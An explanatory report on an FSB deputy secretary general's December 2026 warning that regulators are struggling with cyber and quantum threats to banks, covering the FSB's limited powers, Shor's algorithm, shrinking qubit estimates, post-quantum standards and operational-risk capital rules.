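# The Financial Stability Board official's warning on cyber and quantum risks, December 2026

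## What the FSB official said, and what the FSB can do

On 3 December 2026 Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told a Financial Times banking summit in London that financial regulators are struggling to keep pace with cyber and quantum threats to banks' security. The FSB coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions and the international bodies that write standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. Its recommendations are not legally binding. The US National Security Agency had already warned of AI-powered breakthroughs that threaten encryption, and the day before Moloney spoke a coalition of US technology companies had urged organisations to adopt more advanced encryption.

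The public record of the talk is a short Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks*. No transcript or FSB text has turned up. Reuters quoted only twelve of Moloney's words and paraphrased the rest, so readers should be cautious about relying on the exact wording of his other reported remarks.

Speaking of the toolkits that authorities would need to protect banks against rapid advances in hacking and decryption, Moloney said it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". The supervisory toolkit consists of the capital rules, guidance, inspections, tests, reporting duties and sanctions that authorities use to make firms safer. This is a larger admission than saying that regulators are behind. An authority that is behind but knows how to proceed needs money and staff, whereas Moloney was saying that how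 to proceed is itself unclear. Reuters counted the comments among the bluntest so far from a financial watchdog on the subject.

He said that individual governments treat risks such as quantum-powered decryption as a matter of national security and may hold conflicting views on what to do, which makes the problem awkward for a global body like the FSB. He wanted standard-setting bodies to coordinate more closely so that they can get messages about cyber resilience to financial firms. In Reuters' paraphrase, he said that making banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, was "not necessarily" the right way to make them resilient against cyberattacks. He said national cybersecurity centres would play an important role. The Reuters story contains no new rule, deadline or proposal from him.

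### Who was speaking

Moloney is a career regulator. He took up his post on 1 September 2024, according to the FSB's *Martin Moloney appointed Deputy Secretary General of the Financial Stability Board* (2024), after three years as secretary general of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the standard-setter for securities markets. Before that he ran Jersey's financial regulator and advised the Central Bank of Ireland on risk and regulation. XLoD Global's speaker biography, *Martin Moloney*, adds ten years in the Irish Department of Finance and a first job in British banking. His career makes him a good source on what regulators can do about the risk of encryption failing, which is mostly what he talked about, but not an authority on when it might fail.

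In an earlier talk on AI, crypto-assets and faster payments (*Keynote by Martin Moloney, Deputy Secretary General, FSB*), Moloney had already called for more investment in supervisory expertise and for coordinated global action. The candour about not seeing the way forward seems to be new.

Moloney was not announcing an FSB position, though. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the FSB's principal spokesperson is its Chair, currently Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Moloney belongs to the secretariat in Basel, which has 40 members, most of them on secondment from member authorities, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. His superior there is the secretary general, John Schindler, and even Schindler's speeches can carry a disclaimer. The published text of a July 2026 speech, *Multilateralism, Utopia and the Financial Stability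 Board* (2026), opens with a note that the views are the speaker's own and may not reflect those of the FSB or its members. Moloney's London remarks are likewise best read as the informed view of a senior official, which the member governments have not endorsed.

The closest thing to an official FSB position is Bailey's letter of 31 August 2026 to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wrote that the most immediate concern raised by frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) was its effect on cyber risk. In the accompanying press release, the FSB (2026) said it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". Three months later, its deputy secretary general still could not explain how it would act, which suggests that it had made little progress.

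### Who sits at the table

The G20 created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, out of a smaller body called the Financial Stability Forum. Its members are institutions, so a country can have several. The Charter lists three for the United States (the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission) and three for Britain (the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority). The list covers 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China, India, Brazil, Hong Kong and Switzerland. It also includes the European Union, which is presumably why some FSB pages count 25. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, two other international institutions and the standard-setters are also members.

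All of them meet in the Plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body, which decides by consensus. In his July speech, Schindler said that the consensus shifts when governments change, because finance ministries bring their governments' priorities to the discussions. He conceded that the shifts of recent years may have been larger or faster than before, but denied that they had stopped the FSB's work.

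The FSB's membership list, as last amended in 2018, includes no national cybersecurity centre or intelligence agency. The Charter reserves membership for authorities responsible for financial stability and for international bodies. So when Moloney said that cybersecurity centres will play an important role, he was referring to organisations outside the FSB. The Chair may invite outsiders to Plenary meetings, and working groups may include them, but they have no part in consensus decisions.

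### From Basel to a bank

People tend to use "regulation" for three different activities, and Moloney's complaint makes more sense when they are separated. Standard-setting means agreeing internationally on what the rules should contain, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision does for banks and IOSCO does for securities markets. Regulation in the strict sense means writing binding rules, which only a legislature or an authority with powers under national or EU law can do. Supervision is the ongoing oversight of individual firms, which includes reading their reports, sending in inspectors, ordering a bank to fix a weakness and punishing it if it refuses. Many authorities, such as the Federal Reserve, both regulate and supervise.

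The FSB is more a peer of the standard-setters than their superior. They report to it, and it reviews their work for overlaps and gaps, but the Charter protects their independence. The FSB may also develop its own standards where a gap lies outside every other body's field or where an issue cuts across sectors. Cyber risk cuts across sectors because a bank, an insurer and a stock exchange may all depend on the same cloud company. The FSB's difficulty is therefore probably not a lack of permission to work on the subject.

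The FSB's work on failing banks shows how its process can succeed. After 2008, governments wanted the largest banks to be able to collapse without a taxpayer rescue. In November 2015 the FSB published a standard on total loss-absorbing capacity, which said that the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide should carry enough equity and long-term debt for their own investors to bear the losses and restore the bank's capital. The minimum was 16% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily) from January 2019 and 18% from January 2022. G20 leaders endorsed the standard the same month it was published.

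At that point no bank had a legal duty to comply. That changed in the United States in December 2016, when the Federal Reserve adopted a regulation under American law. The Fed chose to require 18% from the start of 2019. The European Union wrote its own version into its capital regulation in 2019. The FSB's terms gave banks from emerging economies, in practice Chinese banks, until 2025. Once each rule was in force, supervisors could check a bank's balance sheet against it and act on a shortfall.

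More than three years passed between the FSB's text and the first day an American bank had to comply. Conditions were favourable, because everyone agreed on the aim, the authorities involved held the necessary powers in their own countries, and the requirement amounted to a number that a supervisor could verify. A standard on withstanding cyberattacks or replacing encryption would have to go through the same process with fewer of these advantages.

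### Why it can recommend but not compel

The FSB describes itself as an organisation with no treaty basis, whose agreed policies "are not legally binding" and do not replace national rule-making. Article 23 of its Charter states that the Charter is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. The FSB's Articles of Association (2013) also allow members to withdraw from any activity or decision, at any time, if it does not fit their legal or policy frameworks. A government that classes decryption as a national security matter could easily invoke that clause.

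The FSB has no legal power to make governments legislate, so it relies on its members' commitments and on publicity. Members commit to implement international standards and undergo peer reviews, and the FSB reports on how they do, which can embarrass governments that do badly. In October 2026 it published a review of public-sector backstops, the arrangements for lending public money to a bank while the authorities wind it up or restructure it. The following month Wood (2026), introducing an interview with Schindler in *Q&A*, listed China and the European Union among the jurisdictions with a failing grade on bank backstops.

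The FSB's other recent work is similar. On cross-border payments, where the G20 asked for a roadmap in 2020, Schindler was pleased that 29 jurisdictions had volunteered to draw up action plans. In November, the FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) said that meaningful progress would depend on jurisdictions carrying out those plans. On AI, Hodge (2026) reported in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* that the FSB had issued 12 practices for financial institutions to consider. The FSB can do little more than make such suggestions to private firms.

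This arguably matters less than it seems. The officials who sit on the FSB run the central banks, ministries and regulators that hold binding powers at home, so they can carry out the policies they agree on. The FSB makes this argument itself. Schindler added that they have a reason to do so, because financial activity tends to move to wherever the rules are weakest, and a country with open markets cannot keep out the resulting risk. The loss-absorbing standard supports both arguments. The case is weaker for cyber threats, because finance officials hold only some of the powers and knowledge, and security agencies hold much of the rest.

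### The cryptography behind the warning

Encryption scrambles data using a key, in effect a long secret number, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks use it whenever a customer logs in, a card payment crosses a network or a backup goes into storage. In the simplest arrangement, the sender and receiver share one key. This works well unless two parties who have never met need to agree on a key over a line that others may be listening to.

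Public-key cryptography solves this with a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anybody can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A bank's computers use such signatures to confirm that a payment order or a software update is genuine. The system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains the product of two prime numbers. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is quick, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes longer. When the product has more than 600 digits, a common size today, no publicly known method can find the two primes on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

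A quantum computer calculates with qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Its programs make these combinations interfere, so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. It would offer no advantage for most everyday work, but it needs vastly fewer steps than an ordinary computer for a few problems, including those that RSA and its main rival, elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on for security. Specialists call a machine large and reliable enough to break this cryptography a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, and none exists yet.

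Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is a family of encryption and signature methods based on other mathematical problems, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum solution. Despite its name, PQC runs on ordinary computers, so a bank needs no quantum hardware to adopt it. Cryptographers judge the methods to be strong because they have tried to break them and failed, but nobody has proved that they will remain secure.

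The news in early December conflated three threats. One is AI-driven hacking, in which an attacker uses an AI model to find software flaws or trick staff, and so bypasses encryption without breaking the mathematics behind it. Security agencies think AI could make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit software flaws, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). PQC does not protect a bank if an attacker tricks an administrator into revealing a password.

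Quantum decryption attacks the encryption itself, using a machine that nobody has built, and PQC is the intended defence. AI might also find new mathematical attacks on the encryption, such as a shortcut for one of the hard problems it relies on. These attacks need no quantum computer and may run on hardware that anyone can rent. They could in principle break the newer methods as well as the old, so moving to PQC is a good defence against only some of them.

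According to Reuters, Moloney spoke of "hacking and decryption", and his one specific example was quantum-powered decryption. It is not clear from the story whether he was also thinking of the AI discoveries behind the National Security Agency's warning.

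## How quantum computers threaten bank encryption

The quantum threat to banks dates from 1994, when Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. RSA encryption is secure only as long as factoring is slow. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* describes how the machine finds the period of a repeating sequence instead of searching for the factors directly. The factors can then be calculated from that period using number theory older than quantum computing.

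### From a repeating sequence to the factors

The number 2 is one of the smaller numbers that share no factor with 21. Dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on) by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1. The sequence then repeats every six steps, so its period is 6.

A remainder of 1 after six steps means that 2⁶ − 1, or 63, is a multiple of 21. Because 6 is even, 63 splits into (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. Since 21 divides 7 × 9 but doesn't divide either 7 or 9 alone, one of its prime factors must divide 7 and the other must divide 9. The factors are therefore the largest number that divides both 21 and 7, which is 7, and the largest that divides both 21 and 9, which is 3. Euclid's method finds such common divisors almost instantly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

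Some starting numbers fail, and another must be chosen. With 5, the period is again 6, but 5³ + 1 is 126, a multiple of 21, and 5³ − 1 is 124, which has no factor in common with 21. Shor showed that a random choice works at least half the time when the target is the product of two different primes, as in RSA.

An ordinary computer can do all of this except find the period. The period for a 2,048-bit key (RSA-2048, the common size, which is more than 600 digits long) can run to hundreds of digits, so counting along the sequence to find it is hopeless.

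A quantum computer uses interference to find the period. To factor 21, it would put one group of qubits into an equal combination of all the numbers from 0 to 511. It would then use a second group to compute, in a single pass, the remainder when 2 raised to each of those numbers is divided by 21. Reading the qubits at this point would give one random number and destroy the rest, so the common description of the machine as trying every answer at once is misleading.

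The machine instead applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which turns a repeating pattern into its frequency, much as audio software picks the notes out of a chord. Most possible readings cancel out, but those near multiples of 512 ÷ 6, about 85.3, reinforce each other, so the machine will probably show 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 or 427. If it shows 427, the closest fraction to 427/512 with a denominator below 21 is 5/6, and the denominator, 6, is the period. A reading of 171 leads to 1/3, whose denominator is only a divisor of the period, but trying small multiples of 3 soon gives 6. A reading of 0 gives no information about the period, so the operator has to run the machine again.

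The number field sieve, the best method known for ordinary computers, takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the key's length, while the work in Shor's method grows only as a modest power. Few specialists dispute the mathematics, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalised the attacks on RSA-2048 and on a standard elliptic curve in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Doubts about the threat concern whether anyone can build the quantum computer needed to carry out these attacks.

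### Elliptic curves and AES

In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), Shor recalled that he started with the discrete logarithm problem before turning to factoring. The discrete logarithm problem is also the basis of elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the owner of a key adds a public point G on a curve to itself a secret number of times, k, to get another public point, Q. Computing Q from k is easy, but there is no known efficient way to compute k from Q on an ordinary computer.

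The quantum attack computes a × G + b × Q for all values of a and b at once. Since Q is k copies of G, raising a by k and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged. The results therefore repeat in a pattern that depends on k, and the Fourier transform reveals that pattern. Elliptic-curve keys are typically 256 bits, much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength. That was an advantage against ordinary computers, but a smaller quantum computer can break them than is needed for RSA.

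AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, is much less vulnerable to quantum attack. It is symmetric, meaning both sides use the same key, and nobody has found a repeating pattern in it that Shor's method could exploit. The best general quantum attack is Lov Grover's 1996 search method, which reduces the number of trials to roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. A 128-bit AES key would still require about 2⁶⁴ trials, mostly run one after another, which would take more than half a million years at a million trials a second. With 256-bit keys, the attack is not a practical concern.

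A bank can therefore keep using AES, but it usually relies on public-key cryptography to deliver the AES key. An attacker who breaks the public-key cryptography can get the key and read the data without breaking AES.

### Where banks depend on it

If a quantum computer broke public-key cryptography, an attacker could read secrets, or could forge signatures to impersonate a bank, a customer or a software supplier. Which risk is greater depends on what the cryptography is used for.

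| Use in finance | What public-key cryptography does | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking session | Agrees the session's AES key and proves that the website is the bank's | Both: reading the session, and impersonating the bank |
| Payment messages between banks | Signs orders and often sets up the keys that encrypt them | Mainly forgery of orders, with some exposure of their contents |
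| Card authentication | Lets a shop terminal check a chip card without contacting the bank | Forgery of cards for offline payments |
| Software updates | Proves that code comes from the supplier | Forgery: hostile code that systems accept as genuine |
| Signed contracts and electronic identity | Ties a document or login to a person | Forgery |
| Crypto-assets | Authorises a transfer | Forgery, which here amounts to theft |

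Cards are less exposed than the table may suggest, because the chip and the bank usually rely on a shared symmetric key when a terminal contacts the bank to approve a payment. Software updates probably deserve more attention than they get, since one forged signature could compromise thousands of machines. The exposure also extends well beyond customer-facing systems. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists administrators' access to cloud servers, secure start-up of computers and multi-factor logins among the things that elliptic curves protect.

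Babbush and colleagues wrote mainly about crypto-assets, where forgery has the harshest consequences. A bank that receives a forged payment order has limits, fraud checks and a chance of getting the money back. Most blockchains (the shared ledgers that record crypto-assets) offer no recourse. Bitcoin hides many public keys until their owners spend, which leaves a thief about ten minutes, the average time the network takes to record a transaction. Babbush and colleagues estimated that a fast quantum computer that had prepared in advance could derive a private key in about nine minutes. About 1.7 million bitcoins are held in an old format that permanently exposes the public key. Owners who have lost their private keys cannot move these coins to safer addresses.

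### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker needs a working quantum computer at the time of a payment to forge it, but can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later." A bank has no reliable way to notice the copying, because it leaves the data and the service intact.

Modern web connections create a new key for each session and then delete it, so that someone who later steals the server's long-term key still cannot read old traffic. This protection fails against a quantum computer, because an attacker who recorded the session has the public halves of the session key that the two sides exchanged and can use Shor's algorithm to compute the private halves.

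The risk is greater for data that stay sensitive longer. A one-time passcode is worthless after a minute, but identity documents, medical details in an insurance file or the records of a private bank's clients may need protection for decades.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned the timing into an inequality. Let x be the years the data must stay secret, y the years the organisation needs to migrate to safe encryption, and z the years until a capable quantum computer exists. The data are at risk if

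x + y > z.

Suppose customer records must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 7, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 12 years away. A record the bank sends today is safe because it needs protection only until year 10. A record sent in year 7, on the last day of the old encryption, needs protection until year 17, so anyone who copied it could read it during the last five years it must stay secret. Everything the bank sends with the old encryption after year 2 is exposed for part of the time it needs protection. Migrating in two years instead of seven would remove this risk.

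Nobody knows z, but a bank can estimate x and has some control over y. For signatures, x mostly doesn't matter, because a bank only has to replace them before a quantum computer can break them. The exceptions are keys built into equipment. A cash machine that a bank installs this year may still be checking software updates with the same key in the late 2030s.

### The shrinking machine

Error correction accounts for most of the size of a useful quantum computer. Physical qubits lose their state easily, and designers typically assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong. An attack on RSA-2048 needs billions of operations in a row, so engineers spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check them constantly for errors.

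Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that the attack would need 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered the estimate to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. He calculated that the attack would keep 1,280 logical qubits in storage, at 430 physical qubits each, and another 131 in active use, at 1,352 each. The part of the machine that computes would need a further 170,352 physical qubits, bringing the total to 897,864, which he rounded up to a million. Each run would last about 12 hours, and the attack would need about nine runs, plus an allowance for failures.

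Both papers assume the same flat grid of qubits, each linked only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and a round of error correction every microsecond. The twentyfold reduction came entirely from theory, so a supervisor who followed only hardware announcements would have missed it. Gidney used approximate arithmetic that needs far less memory, packed idle qubits more densely, and found a way to use fewer qubits to make the special quantum states that the hardest operations consume.

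Longer RSA keys would not delay a quantum attack by much. In Gidney's figures, going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits roughly doubles the number of logical qubits needed, from 1,399 to 2,692, and multiplies the number of the hardest operations by about six.

A quantum computer needs fewer resources to break elliptic-curve cryptography than to break RSA. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated in 2026 that under half a million physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in 18 to 23 minutes on similar hardware. This is because the attack needs at most 90 million of the hardest operations, compared with 6.5 billion for RSA-2048. They published a cryptographic proof that they have the key part of the method but withheld the method to avoid helping attackers. Withholding it was probably responsible, but it means that regulators can no longer count on published research to show how the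 next attack works.

Other researchers lowered the estimated number of qubits in 2026 by assuming different machines. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, used a more compact error-correcting code to bring the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 below 100,000 physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues objected that the design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, in a layout that does not fit on a flat chip, and that nobody has an efficient way to decode its errors. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, proposed using single atoms, held and moved by lasers, as qubits. Atoms can connect over long distances, which reduces the number of qubits needed, but they are slow. The smallest designs for breaking elliptic-curve encryption need about 10,000 qubits, and a design with about 26,000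 would take ten days.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, also gives the lowest qubit count for breaking RSA-2048 within days. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed so that bit-flips (a 0 turning into a 1 or the reverse), one of the two main kinds of error, are extremely rare. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit-flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, and the atom estimate also comes from a company with an interest in its own design, Oratomic.

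| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, long-range links |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms |
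| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting grid |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days | Neutral atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | About an hour | Cat qubits |

In the RSA rows, the fall from 20 million qubits to under a million is a like-for-like improvement. The lower figures, down to 23,000, are not directly comparable because they replace a large number of fairly ordinary qubits with a smaller number of qubits that nobody can yet make or connect at that scale.

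The time needed to break each key limits how much harvested data an attacker could decrypt. At five days per key, Gidney's machine would break about 70 RSA keys a year. For elliptic-curve keys the figure would be above 20,000, but a large bank may open millions of sessions a day, each with its own key. The first owners of such a machine would therefore have to choose their targets. Older systems that protect every session with the same RSA key would be the obvious first targets, because breaking that key would expose the entire archive.

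### The hardware of late 2026

Existing machines are much smaller. IBM (2026) announced in November that its next processor, Nighthawk r3, will be built to carry out 10,000 operations accurately. The company also said it plans to pass 1,000 qubits in 2027. Cain and colleagues reported that atom-based machines had run fault-tolerant computations with up to about 500 qubits. Experimenters have also trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but they did not compute with them.

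Logical qubits are the better measure, and results with them have begun to improve. Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion computers, worked with the bank JPMorganChase on error-corrected runs of two algorithms. The largest run of one of them used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The researchers did not claim that the whole computation was fault-tolerant. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, put the failure rate of Quantinuum's Helios processor at 0.0005%, a record low. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, described a calculation on 70 logical qubits, the most in the three reports. Breaking RSA-2048 takes about 1,400 logical qubits running reliably for hours at a time.

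IBM's planned Starling computer would not be a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, though its successor might be. IBM (2026) still expects to deliver Starling in 2029. The design calls for about 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. Breaking RSA-2048 would take seven times as many logical qubits and more than 60 times as many operations. Breaking a 256-bit curve would take six times as many logical qubits, but Starling could run roughly enough operations if IBM counts them in a comparable way.

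### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics can point to quantum computers' poor record of factoring. The largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on real hardware is 21, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?*. Ordinary computers have factored far larger numbers. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. That record came from a faster implementation of the known method, and RSA-2048 remained well out of reach.

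The estimates also leave out some of the difficulty. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, pointed out that Gidney's grid has no defective qubits, whereas real chips do, and working around them takes extra resources. For atoms, the published error-correction cycle takes several milliseconds, but the estimate assumes one millisecond, and nobody has combined the separate demonstrations in a single apparatus. Shor warned in the 1990s that small quantum computers might be possible but large ones might run into fundamental difficulties.

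Theorists showed in 1995 and 1996 that if the error rate of physical qubits is below a certain threshold, adding more of them makes a logical qubit more reliable. Experimenters have since operated below that threshold, by a factor of two when using atoms as qubits. Scaling up remains very hard, but no known physical law rules it out.

The current factoring record, 21, is also a weak guide to progress. A quantum computer without error correction can perform thousands of operations, as Pappalardo and colleagues noted, but a serious factoring attempt needs billions. The record may therefore stay at trivial numbers for years and then jump. The same researchers proposed an intermediate test, solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, but the quantum version uses every component of the attack on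 RSA-2048, so a successful run would be a much better warning than factoring 35.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he still backed the US proposal to phase out vulnerable encryption between 2030 and 2035, writing, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". Google has since set a 2029 target for its own migration. The engineering objections are good reasons to distrust any precise date for the machine, but they do little to justify waiting, since a bank that needs seven years to migrate would have to be confident that the machine is many years away.

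### The replacement standards

Banks can migrate to three post-quantum cryptography standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2024, after a public competition that began in 2016. The standards are legally binding only for the US government's own systems, not for banks, but software suppliers worldwide have adopted them.

ML-KEM replaces the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. One side publishes a key, the other uses it to encrypt a random secret, and both then use the secret with a cipher such as AES. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. Ordinary linear equations are easy to solve, but when each equation contains a small unknown error and there are hundreds of unknowns, no efficient solution is known for any kind of computer. This is called a lattice problem because it amounts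 to finding the nearest point in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions.

ML-DSA is the general-purpose replacement for today's digital signatures. Its security depends on the same kind of lattice problem and on the difficulty of finding solutions made up of small numbers. SLH-DSA also produces signatures but relies only on a secure hash function, which condenses any file into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse or fake. Cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades, so SLH-DSA is the conservative choice and the backup if lattice-based methods are broken.

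The new methods take up more space. These are the sizes in bytes at NIST's middle security level, next to the methods they replace:

| Method | Job | Public key | Wrapped secret or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 (elliptic curve) | Key agreement | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key agreement | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ECDSA P-256 (elliptic curve) | Signature | 64 | 64 |
| RSA-2048 | Signature | 256 | 256 |
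| ML-DSA-65 | Signature | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-192s | Signature | 48 | 16,224 |

ML-KEM is fast, and the extra kilobyte or two it adds when a connection opens is hardly noticeable for a web server. Signatures are harder to adopt. A single connection may carry several of them, a chip card has little memory, and some payment formats reserve a fixed space too small for a 3,309-byte signature. SLH-DSA is also slow to sign, which makes it more suitable for software updates than for a stream of payments. This is partly why many organisations have begun with key agreement, which is easier to change and protects traffic recorded today from being decrypted later by a quantum computer.

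The new methods have no proof of security, so researchers can still find a weakness after years of expert scrutiny. This happened in 2022 to SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's process. Two Belgian researchers, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke it in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. SIKE used different mathematics from the three standards, so the attack does not work on them. Because of the risk of late discoveries, many engineers run an old and a new method together during the transition, so that an attacker has to break both. Researchers have since begun using AI systems to look for weaknesses in lattices, and a panel of cryptographers has published an initial assessment of findings by Anthropic.

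### Knowing what to replace

A bank that decides to migrate must first find where it uses cryptography. This is hard because programmers have put it into mobile apps, databases, card terminals, backup tapes and products from suppliers that may no longer exist. A cryptographic inventory records the method and key length of each use, the data or transaction it protects, how long that protection has to last, and who can change it. Without an inventory, a bank cannot sensibly estimate either x or y in Mosca's inequality. It also cannot tell which systems to change first. A long-lived archive of client files should usually come before a service that handles only one-time passcodes.

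Crypto-agility is the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another quickly, without rebuilding the systems that use it. In an agile system, applications request a signature from a shared service, and administrators choose the method there. In a rigid system, a programmer may have written RSA directly into the code fifteen years ago and assumed that every signature would be 256 bytes long. Agility costs money and adds a risk, because an attacker may trick a system that supports several methods into using the weakest. But if a bank replaced RSA with ML-DSA in the same rigid way, it would have to search all its systems again if someone found a flaw in the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA.

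## The tools regulators built for cyber risk before 2026

Capital requirements are bank regulators' most familiar tool and the one with the most international agreement. The way regulators calculate them largely supports Moloney's view, reported in The Jerusalem Post, that more capital is not necessarily the answer to cyberattacks.

### How the capital charge works

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and other assets, funded by €94 billion of deposits and other debts and €6 billion from its shareholders. The €6 billion is its capital. If €4 billion of the assets become worthless, the shareholders lose most of their money but the bank can still repay everyone else. If €7 billion become worthless, it can't repay them all. The bank has already put its capital into loans, buildings and computers, so "holding" capital doesn't mean keeping cash in reserve.

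Most of a typical bank's capital requirement covers loans that may go bad. Another part covers operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* lists hacking damage and theft of information among these losses, as well as mis-selling, accounting errors and natural disasters.

The calculation starts from a "business indicator", a stand-in for the bank's size that combines its income and expenses from lending, services and trading, averaged over three years. The bank takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of anything between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. With an indicator of €10 billion, the sum is

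(€1 billion × 12%) + (€9 billion × 15%) = €1.47 billion.

The bank then multiplies this by a factor based on its past losses. If the factor is 1, the capital requirement for operational risk is €1.47 billion. The loss multiplier is

ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8),

where ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, B is the €1.47 billion and L is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The multiplier equals 1 when L equals B, which for this bank means losses averaging €98 million a year. The logarithm and the power of 0.8 soften the effect of higher or lower losses:

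| Average annual losses | Loss multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| €49 million | 0.83 | €1.22 billion |
| €98 million | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €148 million | 1.13 | €1.67 billion |

The last row shows what would happen if a single cyberattack cost the bank €500 million. Its average annual loss over ten years would rise by €50 million, and it would need about €200 million more capital until the loss dropped out of the ten-year record.

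### What capital can and cannot do about an attack

If attackers lock the bank's payment system, the bank needs a clean backup, spare equipment and staff who have practised the recovery to restart it. The €1.47 billion in capital does not restart the system, retrieve customer records that thieves have copied or replace a cipher that someone has learned to break. A bank with plenty of capital can afford to prepare for all of this, but the formula gives it little reason to. IT costs do not count towards the business indicator, so two banks with the same income and loss record have the same requirement even if only one has ever tested its backups.

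The formula is also backward-looking. A ten-year loss record contains some information about fraud and ordinary hacking, which happen all the time. But no bank is known to have lost money to a quantum computer or to an AI-discovered flaw in the mathematics of encryption, so neither threat appears in the record.

Still, capital matters after a cyber incident. Without enough of it, a bank that has to compensate customers, pay fines and rebuild its systems could become insolvent. Other banks are also more willing to lend to an institution that can clearly absorb the loss. But depositors who could not reach their money for a week may withdraw it as soon as the bank reopens, and even a solvent bank can then run out of cash.

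Capital rules may also reward better controls. In the example, a bank that halved its average losses would need €250 million less capital. If its shareholders expect a 10% annual return, that is worth roughly €25 million a year to the bank, on top of the losses it avoids. But the average covers every kind of operational loss, not only hacking, so a bank with excellent security and a mis-selling scandal would still need more capital. National authorities may remove the effect by setting the multiplier at 1 for all their banks. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* records that Canada counts a bank's loss history and Australia does not, so avoiding attacks does not lower an Australian bank's capital requirement through the formula.

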